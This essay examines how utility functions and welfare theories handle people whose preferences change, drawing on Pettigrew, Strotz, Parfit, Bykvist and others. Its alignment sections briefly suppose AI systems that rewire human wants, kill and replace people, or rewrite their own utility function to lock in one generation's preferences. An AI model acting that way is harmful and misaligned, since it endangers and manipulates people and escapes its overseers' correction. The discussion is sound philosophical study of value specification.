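# Value specification and the indeterminacy of utility under preference change

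## Preferences, utility functions and the problem of specifying values

Value specification is the task of stating, directly or through a procedure for learning it, what an agent or AI system should pursue. When the aim is one person's good, the standard tool is a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers more. But preferences change over a person's life, sometimes because of the very choice the utility function is meant to guide. Philosophers, welfare economists and AI researchers have each had to ask which preferences the function should then represent.

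Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes a woman, Aneri, who has two job offers, one to train as a police officer and the other to work as a conservation officer for her local council. At present she values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction, though she would mostly follow protocols written by others. Police work leaves very little. If her values stay as they are, conservation will suit her well and police work will frustrate her. But Aneri also knows that people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs, and that police training will probably lead her to value conformity more. If it does, police work will fit her new values very slightly better than conservation fits her present ones.

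Conservation is the better job for her by her present values, but police work is better by the values it would give her. She would still have these two answers even if she knew exactly what each job involves and how each would change her.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes preferences as subjective, because they belong to somebody, and comparative, because they compare one thing with another, whereas "good" and "desired" apply to a single thing. Some economists have defined preference by choice alone, as Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. By that definition, Aneri prefers conservation if she picks it. The definition is inadequate for her problem because people have preferences among things they cannot choose between, such as which lottery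 prize they would like to win, and because Aneri wants to know what to choose before there is any choice to observe. The preferences that matter here are states of mind that help to cause choices.

Numbers can usually represent a person's ranking of options if the ranking is complete (of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 represent a ranking of three outcomes as well as 100, 7 and 1 do. When she has to decide under uncertainty, it also matters how much she prefers one outcome to another. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to work this out from her preferences among gambles. Her best outcome gets the number 1 and her worst gets 0. If she is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a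 gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome gets 0.7.

With such numbers in hand, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is if she performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states s of the world, P(s | a) is her confidence in s supposing she does a, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. Orthodox decision theorists hold that a rational person picks an act with the highest expected utility.

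Suppose that, on her present values, Aneri gives the conservation post a utility of 8 if it turns out as the council describes it and 4 if budget cuts reduce it to form-filling. She thinks the first outcome is 75% likely. She gives police work a utility of 5 in a community team and 3 on custody duty, and thinks these equally likely. Conservation then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, and police work 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4. On the values she would have after police training, community police work rises to 9 and custody duty to 7. The conservation post as described falls to 4, while the form-filling version rises to 6 because it suits someone who loves rules.

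| Utilities taken from | Conservation | Police work |
|---|---|---|
| Her present values | 7 | 4 |
| Her values after police training | 4.5 | 8 |

We can't settle the problem by noting that 8 is more than 7, because the two numbers come from different utility functions and neither function gives a way to compare them. Pettigrew explains that, in the standard theory, we can multiply a person's utilities by any positive number and add any constant, and the result represents her values equally well. If we double every number in her present function and add 1, each expected utility also doubles and gains 1, since the probabilities sum to 1. Conservation then rises from 7 to 15 and police work from 4 to 9, so she makes the same choice. The zero and the unit are as arbitrary as those of a thermometer. 20°C looks like twice 10°C, but the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. Changing the scale preserves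 the order of the options and the relative sizes of the differences between them, but it doesn't preserve whether one option's utility is twice another's.

So Aneri's two functions don't show that an 8 on one is better than a 7 on the other, because 15 would represent her present view of conservation equally well, and 15 is more than 8. Pettigrew's statement that police work would fit her later values slightly better is an extra stipulation. It presupposes a common scale for her two selves, where a self is Aneri as she is at one time or would be in one possible life. Finding such a scale is a separate problem.

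Philosophers also disagree about what the numbers in a utility function represent. Constructivists treat the preference ranking as fundamental and the utility function as a mathematical summary of it. Realists hold that utilities are the degrees to which a person actually values things, and that these, together with her beliefs, determine her ranking. Pettigrew sides with the realists, arguing that people consider what the world is like and what they value before they settle what they prefer. On either view, a utility function describes a person with particular values. If her values change, the formula for expected utility does not determine which of her utility functions to use.

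### Utility, satisfaction and welfare

Economists once used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure, and assumed that a person prefers whatever gives her more of it. Around the turn of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that no one had an accurate way to measure such amounts, and that social scientists should use only rankings. When von Neumann and Morgenstern brought back measurable utilities, they defined them in terms of preferences instead of using them to explain preferences. The older uses survived, so "utility" may mean a number that represents what someone prefers or would choose, the satisfaction she feels, or her welfare, which is how well her life goes for her.

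These can differ in a single decision. Suppose Aneri joins the police because she thinks her town is short of officers, although she expects to enjoy the work less than the alternative. Police work then has higher utility for her in the sense that represents her preferences, but lower utility in the sense of felt satisfaction. Whether her life goes better for her is a further question. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1977 that people's choices reflect their concern for others and their commitments to traditions and moral ideas as well as their own interests. Samuelson wrote of his own model of choice over time that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". One needs a theory of welfare to get from "this option maximizes her utility function" to "this option is best for her".

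Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and little pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, even if she feels nothing when she gets it. Many of them count only the desires she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. Defenders of objective goods hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants them.

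Aneri's case is hardest for desire theorists, because their measure of well-being changes when her desires do. A hedonist needs to know how much pleasure each career would bring her, and someone with a list of objective goods needs to know how many of those goods it would bring. These things are hard to find out, but the measure stays the same when her desires change. (If a hedonist defines pleasure as any feeling that a person likes while she has it, the measure does depend on her attitudes, but only on her attitude to that feeling at that moment.)

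Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, points out that the difficulty affects every "attitude-sensitive" theory, not only desire theories. On an attitude-sensitive theory, a person's welfare depends at least partly on the match between her life and her attitudes to it. Many who believe in objective goods accept a condition of this sort, called the resonance constraint, on which nothing is good for a person if she is indifferent to it. Suppose self-direction is objectively good. Aneri cares about it somewhat now and would care less as a police officer. A theorist who requires her endorsement must still say when she has to give it.

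Idealizing the attitudes does not remove the problem either. John Harsanyi's rational preferences are those a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. They depend on what kind of person she is, so, as Bykvist observes, they can change as she does. One could define the ideal attitudes as those that track a fixed set of valuable things, but then those things, rather than her attitudes, would determine what is good for her. Letting what is better for a person vary with the time of asking is also not enough. Bykvist takes from Thomas Nagel the case of someone who in youth favours his adventurous life over the quiet old age he expects, and in old age favours the quiet. If youth is better for him relative to his youth, and old age relative to his old age, then nobody can say whether his life improved.

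### New information and new wants

Not every change of preference raises this problem. In a derived preference change, new information explains the change, given what the person already wanted. For example, someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities learns otherwise and stops caring which brand she uses, but she still wants healthy teeth. A fundamental preference change is a change in what a person wants for its own sake, which new information about means does not explain. For example, someone grows tired of a favourite mustard and comes to like another better, without having learned anything about either mustard that bears on some further aim.

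Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model of preference change draws this distinction more precisely. In the model, a person has a fixed ranking of possible worlds, each described in every relevant detail, and new information changes only how probable she thinks each world is. A preference that changes for that reason alone has undergone derived change. If her ranking of the worlds itself changes, the change is fundamental. Aneri's preference for conservation would undergo derived change if she discovered that the council's committees dictate every hour of the day. It would undergo fundamental change if, with both jobs completely described, she came to rank them the other way round.

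Information can also change a fundamental preference without justifying the change. A climber hears that a friend has died on a mountain and loses interest in climbing, though her estimate of the risk has not changed. The news altered what she wants without giving her evidence that climbing was a poor means to something she already wanted.

Some economists have denied that explanations of behaviour ever need to include changes in fundamental preferences. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changing prices and incomes, can account for addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising. They treated heroin as an ingredient in producing an underlying good, "euphoria", and assumed that the user's taste for euphoria never changes. Past use raises the cost of producing euphoria, and if her demand for it responds little to cost, she takes more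 heroin over time. Similarly, Aneri might have a lasting taste for being at ease among her colleagues, and police training would change only what it takes to satisfy that taste.

Such models are a useful check on hasty claims that tastes have changed, but they show only that much behaviour can be described as if tastes were fixed, not that tastes are fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects evidence that tastes do change. Feeding and sexual behaviour vary with blood sugar and hormones, and many other habits vary with age. People who practise self-restraint or set out to refine their taste plan for a change in their own motives, which makes little sense if motives never change. Franz Dietrich and Christian List add that redescribing every such case as learning means crediting people with beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of finely divided alternatives.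 The case for treating some changes as fundamental is therefore strong, though any particular example may turn out to be derived.

### Specifying values for an AI system

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, met the same difficulty while working out how to design such systems. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, warned in 1984 against assuming that people have well-defined wishes and merely struggle to express them: "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that human values are "complex and difficult to specify". They imagined a genie that literally enforces whatever moral principles it is given throughout the universe, and they could find no existing moral theory that would be safe to give it. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,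 a non-profit, and "value specification" was a heading in its technical research agenda by the end of 2014.

Value specification is the part of alignment concerned with giving an AI system the right goal, as distinct from getting the system to adopt the goal it is given. Developers currently rely mostly on preferences. They collect people's comparisons of a system's outputs and train the system to produce what people rank higher. Li (2026) writes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that most widely deployed systems rest on the assumption that behaviour in line with human preferences is also in line with human values. Li also surveys critics, some of whom object that preferences may be misinformed, fleeting, or adjusted to constrained circumstances.

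Better data would not fully solve this problem. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) asks whether a machine could in principle learn a utility function that captures what humans care about. It assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited observations, even of a person placed in simulated surroundings with false memories of her life so far. A reader objected that different life experiences give someone different values, so these experiments would reveal many people's utility functions rather than a single one. Shah agreed that the objection, if correct, threatens any design in which an AI maximizes expected utility, however it learns. He suggested starting from the person as she is today and counting her memories to date as part of her. That rule may be sensible, but it gives her present values authority over the others she might have had, and the designer cannot justify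 that choice by observing her behaviour alone.

### What "best for her" leaves open

An adviser who knew everything about Aneri and was told only to do what is best for her would still have to settle three questions. One is which of her preferences count: those she has when she decides, those she will have when she lives with the result, those she holds longest, or some weighted mixture. Aneri would at least be content in either job. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist gives a harder case, in which someone will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she does not.

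The adviser must also choose the period over which to assess Aneri's well-being. Police work might be miserable for the first few months, before her values have adapted to it, and agreeable for the next thirty years, yet in retirement she might regret the whole career. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, distinguishes two questions about even a single period, such as Aneri's police training. The first is how well off she is during the training, which depends on how far the world satisfies everything she cares about at the time, including her past and future. The second is how good the training period is for her, which depends on all the attitudes she ever has towards it. The answers may differ, and Moreno thinks both questions are legitimate.

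Another problem is deciding which preference changes should count. Aneri might come to value conformity because she has seen what happens when officers improvise, because her instructors wore her down, or because somebody drugged her. Her later preferences could be identical in each case, and equally well satisfied. If every satisfied preference counts in full, whatever its origin, then changing what people want serves them as well as giving them what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm feared that changing people's wants would be easier for a powerful machine, which would rewire them to want nothing more than to lie on the ground.

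## Can one function cover a person whose preferences change?

An adviser would not have to choose between Aneri's utility functions if one fixed function could account for her changing preferences. Some philosophers and economists have tried to build such a function by treating a person's changing tastes as circumstances that affect how much she gets of something she values all along. Others measure how far her life satisfies the preferences she has at each time.

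### Tastes as part of the outcome

Erik, another of Pettigrew's characters, can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month to get a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, if he lives that long. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. If he valued the trip by his present taste for rollercoasters, he might well pay, which would be a mistake because he will be ninety when he takes it.

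According to Pettigrew, Erik values bodily pleasure at both ages, and only the things that give him pleasure change. Similarly, someone who wants purchasing power might prefer £10 to $10 on Monday but $10 to £10 on Friday because the exchange rate has moved. Pettigrew also recalls his brother, who hated broccoli and did not want to learn to like it, because then he would end up eating it. His brother was using his present tastes to judge how good it would be to eat broccoli in the future.

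Erik can avoid the mistake with a function that takes his tastes as an input. If x_t is what happens to him at time t, and s_t is his condition at that time, including his tastes, then

U = Σ p(x_t, s_t)

where p is the pleasure that x_t gives to someone in condition s_t. Suppose that on Mondays lemon sorbet gives a person 6 units of pleasure and dark chocolate ice cream 4, and that on Fridays it is the other way round. Lemon on Monday and chocolate on Friday come to 12. The opposite order comes to 8, although she eats the same two tubs. Her favourite flavour changes during the week, but the function doesn't.

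Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, built their case for stable tastes on an economic version of this idea. In their model a household gets no utility directly from the goods it buys. It combines them with time and skill to produce what they call commodities, such as music appreciation, and its utility depends only on those:

U = U(Z₁, …, Z_m), where Z_i = f_i(goods, time, skill and other inputs)

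Alfred Marshall observed that people who hear more good music come to want more of it, and he took this to be a change of taste. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds up "music capital". A practised listener gets more appreciation from an hour of music than a beginner does. She therefore needs less time for the same appreciation and consumes more of it, as she would of any good whose price fell. They treat fashion similarly. People want social distinction, and a new style of coat provides it only until their neighbours have the coat too.

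The method works well when we can name something that the person wants both before and after the change, and that explains why she wanted each particular thing. It covers appetite, ageing, acquired skill and most acquired tastes in food. It fits Aneri badly. A lasting taste for being at ease among colleagues doesn't explain her preferences if she values self-direction for its own sake, because a job that puts her at ease by making her stop caring about self-direction has not given her what she wanted. Pettigrew thinks the most natural candidate for something she values throughout is getting what she prefers or endorses. The function then measures how well her preferences are satisfied, whatever they are, rather than a particular good such as pleasure.

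The choice of an underlying good also affects conclusions about welfare. Stigler and Becker conclude from their model of heroin use that a user who accurately foresaw the consequences has higher utility than if somebody had stopped him. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, recounts how critics, including Thomas Schelling, pointed to addicts in lasting conflict with themselves, some of whom agree to enter rehabilitation centres. Becker replied in 1992 that addicts may have chosen well given what they knew, without knowing how much the next dose would deepen the addiction.

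That answer could explain regret, but it is less able to explain why some addicts restrict their own future access to a drug, which the economist Yuengert lists among the model's failures. If one function governs all of a person's choices, an extra option should not harm her, because she can decline it. She has a reason to remove the option if she expects to choose by different preferences later, or if she expects resisting it to be unpleasant.

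### Functions over whole histories

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can directly prove their thesis. They defend it as a productive way to do economics, because it makes economists look for changes in prices and incomes instead of ending the inquiry at a change of taste. Critics doubt that this is any less arbitrary than appealing to changes of taste. Tyler Cowen sees little difference between saying that listening changes a person's taste for music and saying that it changes the power of music to relax her. Joel Sobel objects that the modeller can freely choose the commodities, the production functions and the levels of skill. Jacobs argues more generally that an economist who assumes a complex enough set of stable preferences can rationalize any sequence of decisions after the fact.

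One function can cover a person whose preferences change if it is defined over histories, where a history is a complete course of events, including her preferences at each moment. She might follow any rule for what to do in each situation she could meet, such as resigning from every job on its second anniversary or adopting whatever opinion she heard last. We can define a function that assigns 1 to every history in which she always follows the rule and 0 to every other history. Her conduct then maximizes this one fixed function, however often her preferences change. Because we can construct such a function for any rule, its existence is no evidence of whether her conduct is good for her. An adviser needs a reason to use one such function rather than another.

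Suppose a woman is deciding whether to stay in her home town or move abroad for the next three years. If she stays, her tastes will not change, and each year will be worth 5 to her. By her present tastes, each year abroad is worth 2. But from the second year abroad she would have new tastes, and by those tastes each year abroad is worth 7. Assume all these numbers are on a common scale.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
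|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying, by present tastes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Moving, by present tastes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Staying, by the tastes of each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Moving, by the tastes of each year | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |

Let F be the function that scores every year by her present tastes, and G the function that scores each year by the tastes she has in that year. Staying beats moving by 15 to 6 under F, but moving beats staying by 16 to 15 under G. Both functions are fixed, since each gives every history one unchanging number. Two advisers who agreed about every fact of her life could still disagree about whether she should move if one used F and the other used G.

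The adviser who uses F can argue that the woman cares about her town now, and that her ceasing to care about it later would not address that concern. The adviser who uses G can argue that she will have to live through years two and three with the tastes she has then, just as Erik will have to ride the rollercoaster at ninety. They might compromise on a weighted average of the two functions. If F gets weight w and G gets 1 − w, staying scores 15 and moving scores 6w + 16(1 − w), or 16 − 10w, so moving scores higher only if w is below one tenth. But the average is a third fixed function, and the choice of w still has to be justified.

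One objection, a version of which Pettigrew credits to the philosopher Sarah Moss, is that the woman's present utilities already include how much weight she wants to give to her values at other times, so there is nothing left to work out. Pettigrew accepts this for anyone who regards utilities as a summary of preferences. As a realist, he distinguishes a person's local utilities, which measure what she values at a given time, from the decision-making utilities she should use when she chooses, and he asks how her decision-making utilities should depend on her local ones. Even someone who rejects his realism faces a difficulty with the objection, since the woman may be asking for advice because she has not decided how much her future tastes should matter. If she has decided, she may change her mind after a year abroad.

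### Consistency over time

One might hope to eliminate F or G by showing that it leads to plans that the woman would later abandon. Economists have studied abandoned plans closely since Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who is free to reconsider a plan will keep to it, given that everything turns out as she expected. In a version of his model with separate years, the value of a plan as she sees it in year τ is

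V_τ = Σ λ(t − τ) × u(c_t, t)

Here c_t is what she consumes in year t, u is the utility she gets from it that year, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the year is. Strotz distinguishes a date from how far away it is. He might give extra weight to drinking champagne next September 26 because it is his birthday, and that weight will stay the same as the day approaches. If he gives it less weight because it is months away, the weight will rise as the months pass.

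Suppose someone gives the current year a weight of 1, the next year 0.5 and the year after that 0.4. In 2029 she compares a benefit of 10 in 2030 with a benefit of 15 in 2031. The earlier one is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her and the later one 0.4 × 15 = 6, so she plans to wait. In 2030 the earlier benefit is worth 10 and the later one 7.5, so she takes the earlier one. She has learned nothing in the meantime, and she likes each benefit as much as before. Strotz proved that, in his model, a person is sure to keep to her plans only if λ(d), the weight on a benefit d years away, equals k^d for some constant k, so that each further year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for example, she prefers the earlier benefit in both years.

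A person who knows that her weights lack this form can bind herself in advance. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. When she can't bind herself, she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Peter Hammond's 1976 example is a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, and would rather abstain than become addicted. But if he tries it, he will want to continue. If he is naive, he tries the drug intending to stop and becomes addicted, the outcome he ranked last, whereas if he is sophisticated, he foresees this and abstains.

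The sophisticated chooser's plan is consistent because he predicts his later preferences correctly. This doesn't show that those preferences are mistaken, or that they wouldn't matter if he came to have them. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) identifies conditions in a single-good setting under which naive and sophisticated choosers make the same plan, and an unchanging utility function can represent it, even though their tastes change. So we can't infer constant tastes from a consistent plan.

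Consistency does not decide between F and G either. If an adviser ranks whole histories by one fixed function, the later part of the best plan will still be the best way to continue when the time comes, because the function is the same and the earlier years have gone as planned. That holds for F, for G and for any average of them. Consistency also leaves the discount rate open. Suppose we score each year by that year's tastes, as G does, but multiply the second year's score by k and the third's by k². Moving scores 13.97 and staying 13.55 when k = 0.9, but staying scores higher, 12.2 to 12.08, when k = 0.8. Both discount rates satisfy Strotz's condition.

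Strotz did not think that consistency settled what is best for a person. He asked at which date a person's choices should have authority, and he doubted there was an answer, since "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared the person to a family of brothers, each of whom controls the family estate for a year and has his own favourites. In practice, he suggested trusting people to divide resources among their own later years, provided none of those years was close. He thought Mr Smith could weigh the Mr Smith of 1960 against the Mr Smith of 1970 as well as anyone else could.

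This suggestion would protect Mr Smith from his own impatience, but it wouldn't help the woman who may move abroad. Strotz's theorem assumes that the utility of a given year's consumption doesn't depend on when the person evaluates it, and he warns that the problem becomes more complicated without that assumption. The woman values a year abroad at 2 before she moves and at 7 afterwards. This difference doesn't come from impatience, because F gives all three years equal weight.

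### Counting satisfaction, whatever the preference

G is attractive because it lets each self judge the part of life she lives through, and Pettigrew calls it "admirably democratic". He nevertheless rejects it, partly because of Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she works on it, she will strongly want to have written a book but care little for the writing itself. By the time she finishes, she will no longer care about having written one. She will never get what she wants at the time she wants it, so the novel adds nothing to her score. Yet Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write it. One could repair the method by letting each self score the whole history, not just her own part. Chinara's selves who are working on the novel would then give credit for the finished book. Pettigrew does not object to that version, which is close to his own view, but anyone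 who adopts it must decide how much weight each self should have.

Pettigrew's other objection is that the method makes it too easy to give up one's values. By this method, Aneri should join the police, and that would remain true however drastically the job would change her, provided she ended up slightly more satisfied. He asks what it would mean to value something if one were willing to stop valuing it whenever that brought more satisfaction.

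Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, argues that changing what someone wants is sometimes the right way to satisfy her. She imagines a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't fix. Ann's parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. John Harsanyi went much further in 1954. In a passage Jacobs quotes, he wrote that a community must decide how to divide its resources between satisfying people's wants and changing those wants.

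Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives a case in which creating and satisfying a preference seems to do no good. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug that will make you wake every morning, for the rest of your life, with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if it goes unsatisfied for an hour. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and Parfit will supply as much of the drug as you need. If each satisfied desire adds 2 to your welfare, the drug adds 730 a year, yet few people would accept the offer.

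Parfit concludes that we should not simply add up a person's satisfied desires, as summative theories do. He contrasts these with global theories, which count only a person's desires about her life as a whole or about some large part of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, so on a global theory the drug makes their lives worse, however many mornings it satisfies their craving. But global desires can change too. Before she leaves, the woman in the three-year example may want a life in her home town. Two years later she may look back over her whole life and be glad that she moved. A global theorist must still choose between these preferences and say what to do about a drug that makes people want to lead an addict's life.

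In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige argued that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, and that only frustrated preferences affect how good things are. In his words, "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". On this view, the desires that Parfit's drug creates add no value, however many there are.

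Fehige's view faces a problem because a person can also reduce frustration by wanting less. Suppose someone's desires have a total strength of 20, of which 18 is satisfied. She could take a pill that would leave her with desires of total strength 5, all satisfied. Her frustration would fall from 2 to 0, so Fehige's principle favours the pill unless her present wish to remain as she is still counts after the pill has removed it. The principle also needs information that G does not contain. The 7 for a year abroad might represent many strong desires, most of them satisfied, or a few desires, all of them satisfied, and Fehige would treat these cases very differently.

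Another reply is that people generally don't want anyone to tamper with their preferences, so changing one frustrates this second-order preference. Zinke answers that one could change the second-order preference first. In her most extreme example, a machine deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and gives her the strongest possible desire for whatever happens to be the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she longs for it to be even. The machine can delete her wish to keep her preferences unaltered too. This answer works only if a preference no longer counts once it is gone. If it still counts, the machine frustrates that wish by removing it.

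One could also subtract a penalty for preference change. Jacobs describes a model by Ng and Wang in which a person can adapt her preferences to what is available, but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. In the three-year example, a penalty of more than 1 would make staying better than moving. If the penalty represents the effort and discomfort of adapting, it is a real consideration, but a painless way of changing her would remove it. If it represents what she loses by her present standards, it reintroduces F.

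Zinke considers a simpler rule, which is to satisfy people's existing preferences and change them only when they cannot be satisfied. This rule allows the parents to steer Ann away from pop music and keeps everybody out of the machine. In the three-year example it favours staying, because nothing prevents the woman from having the life she now wants. But someone who thinks only the amount of satisfaction matters has no reason to put existing preferences first. Zinke suspects that such a reason would have to come from the value of autonomy, or of being the author of one's own preferences, and that appealing to these values means giving up a pure preference theory.

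Putting existing preferences first also raises the question of when they have to exist. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai (2010) explores this question with three utility functions a designer might give a superintelligent AI. The first, U, adds up the utilities of everybody who ever exists in a given history. An AI that maximized U might kill everyone alive and replace them with people who are easier to satisfy, or persuade the living to be content with the world as it is. The second, U′, counts only the people who exist when the AI makes its decision. This removes the incentive to create contented people, but U′ changes whenever somebody is born or dies. An AI that maximizes U′ today can foresee that its successors will serve a different population, so by its current standard it would do better to rewrite itself to serve today's population forever. The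 rewritten function, U″, is stable, but it bases the whole future on the preferences of the people who were alive on one arbitrary date.

The same three options apply to one person if we replace the population with her successive selves. U then corresponds to G, which counts every self in the history that comes about. U′ corresponds to an adviser who changes his recommendations as her tastes change. U″ corresponds to F, which uses the tastes she has on the day she asks. G and F can therefore differ about her for the same reason that U and U″ can differ about humanity.

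Some of Wei Dai's readers were less troubled by U″, because many people alive today care about future people, and an AI that served today's people would take that concern into account. Future people would then have only as much protection as the present generation wanted for them. Another reader argued that an AI with U′ would rewrite itself only if its programmers had made a mistake, because "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on the time. An AI that tries to satisfy today's people in all future years has a reason to lock in their preferences. An AI that tries, in each future year, to satisfy the people who exist in that year has no such reason, but it has a reason to influence who those people will be.

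Wei Dai also considered an approach from Robin Hanson that counts everybody's preferences, including those of people who could exist but never will. A reader pointed out that every logically possible utility function has an exact opposite, so if the AI weighted them all equally, they would cancel out and the sum would favour nothing. The weights would have to be unequal, and Wei Dai knew of no worked-out scheme for choosing them.

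## Comparing lives that would each bring different preferences

Wei Dai's AI would have needed weights for the preferences of people who might never exist. Someone choosing between two careers has a smaller version of that problem, because the career she turns down would have given her preferences she will never have. Bykvist asks whether those preferences affect which career is better for her.

In one of his examples, a philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever life she chooses, she will come to prefer it to the other. In his marriage case, a woman will instead prefer the life she turned down. If she marries, she will develop perfectionist ideas about marriage and decide that hers falls short. If she stays unmarried, her standards will be lower and she will prefer to be married.

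### A grid of possible attitudes

Bykvist represents such choices with a grid. Each row contains the attitudes a person has in one possible life. Each column contains all the attitudes she might have towards one possible life. A positive number means that she favours a life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is indifferent to it. The career choice might look like this:

| | Life as a philosopher | Life as a fiddler |
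|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes as a philosopher | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitudes as a fiddler | 6 | 8 |

To find out what she would think of the philosopher's life if she were a fiddler, we look along the fiddler's row to the philosopher's column, which contains a 6. As a fiddler she would favour both lives, but her own more. The marriage choice might look like this:

| | Married life | Unmarried life |
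|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes if married | −2 | 0 |
| Her attitudes if unmarried | 8 | 6 |

The grid needs to show whether each attitude is positive, negative or neutral, as well as the order of preference, because people can prefer one thing to another without liking it. Bykvist prefers not having a headache to having one, but he is neutral about not having one. If getting whatever he preferred were good for him, he could improve his life by acquiring preferences not to have headaches and then satisfying them. He therefore holds that a thing is good for someone if she favours it, and that preferring it to its absence is not enough.

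Bykvist makes several simplifying assumptions to keep the problem manageable. All the lives are equally long, and in each one the person has an attitude to every life on the grid, held with the same strength throughout. Each attitude concerns a life as a whole, and her preferences in each life are coherent and genuinely her own. So far, only the signs of the numbers and their order within a row have meaning. We can say that the fiddler prefers her own life to the philosopher's, but not that she favours it more strongly than someone in another row favours hers.

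### The contradiction

Two principles about these grids look hard to deny. One, which Bykvist calls World-Bound Well-Being, is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while living it. The other, Dominance, is that life A is better for her than life B if she would prefer A to B whichever of the two she led.

Now suppose the woman considering marriage would not become a perfectionist. If she married, she would grow indifferent to her married life but still think unmarried life worse. If she stayed unmarried, she would be happy with her life but think marriage would have been happier still.

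| | Married life | Unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes if married | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitudes if unmarried | 8 | 6 |

The contradiction follows in a few steps.

1. If she were married, she would be indifferent to her married life, so that life is not good for her.
2. If she were unmarried, she would favour her unmarried life, so that life is good for her.
3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is. Married life is therefore not better for her than unmarried life.
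4. But she prefers married life if she is married, since 0 is more than −2, and also if she is unmarried, since 8 is more than 6. By Dominance, married life is better for her.

The argument doesn't depend on comparing numbers in different rows, so denying that such comparisons make sense doesn't avoid its conclusion. Someone who believes that a good life must also be objectively worthwhile faces the same contradiction if the two lives are equally worthwhile and she uses the person's preferences to decide between them.

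In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) asked what it is prudentially right to do when a choice will shape one's preferences. In the 2007 paper that presents the contradiction, Bykvist asked which life is better for the person. A revised version from 2010 replaces the claim that preferences determine what is better for a person with the claim that she must prefer what is better for her. On the last grid, unmarried life is good for her and married life is not, so she would have to prefer unmarried life, but she would not prefer it in either life. The revised argument is therefore also a problem for someone who denies that a preference can make one life better than another but still expects a person to prefer the better one.

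### Choosing whose preferences to use

Better information would remove some of these conflicts. Many people want to be married only if they would still want it once they were, and they would lose interest if they learned that they wouldn't. But someone who thinks marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not she will go on caring about it.

The contradiction disappears if we say only that a life is better for her relative to the attitudes she has in a particular life. On the last grid, neither life is good for her relative to her attitudes if married, both are good for her relative to her attitudes if unmarried, and married life is better relative to either set of attitudes. But this does little to help the philosopher choose. She already knew that academic life is better for her relative to the attitudes she would have in Oxford, and that fiddling is better relative to those she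 would have in Sweden. She wanted to know which life would be better for her. Bykvist regards relativizing as a last resort.

An adviser could instead defer to the preferences she actually has. If that means the preferences she has in whichever life she leads, then the answer depends on her choice. Whichever she becomes, a philosopher or a fiddler, that life is better for her. In the marriage case, suppose the woman marries and becomes a perfectionist. Her actual preferences favour unmarried life, so unmarried life is better for her. But if she had stayed unmarried, her actual preferences would have favoured marriage. Unmarried life is therefore better for her, yet it would not have been better for her if she had led it. Bykvist finds this impossible to accept.

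This method is also useless for making a decision. To find out which option is right, she would have to know which one she will take, and someone who already believes that she will go to Oxford is no longer deciding whether to go. We might instead call an option right if it would be at least as good as the alternatives by the preferences she would have after taking it. Both careers pass that test, but neither marrying nor staying unmarried does.

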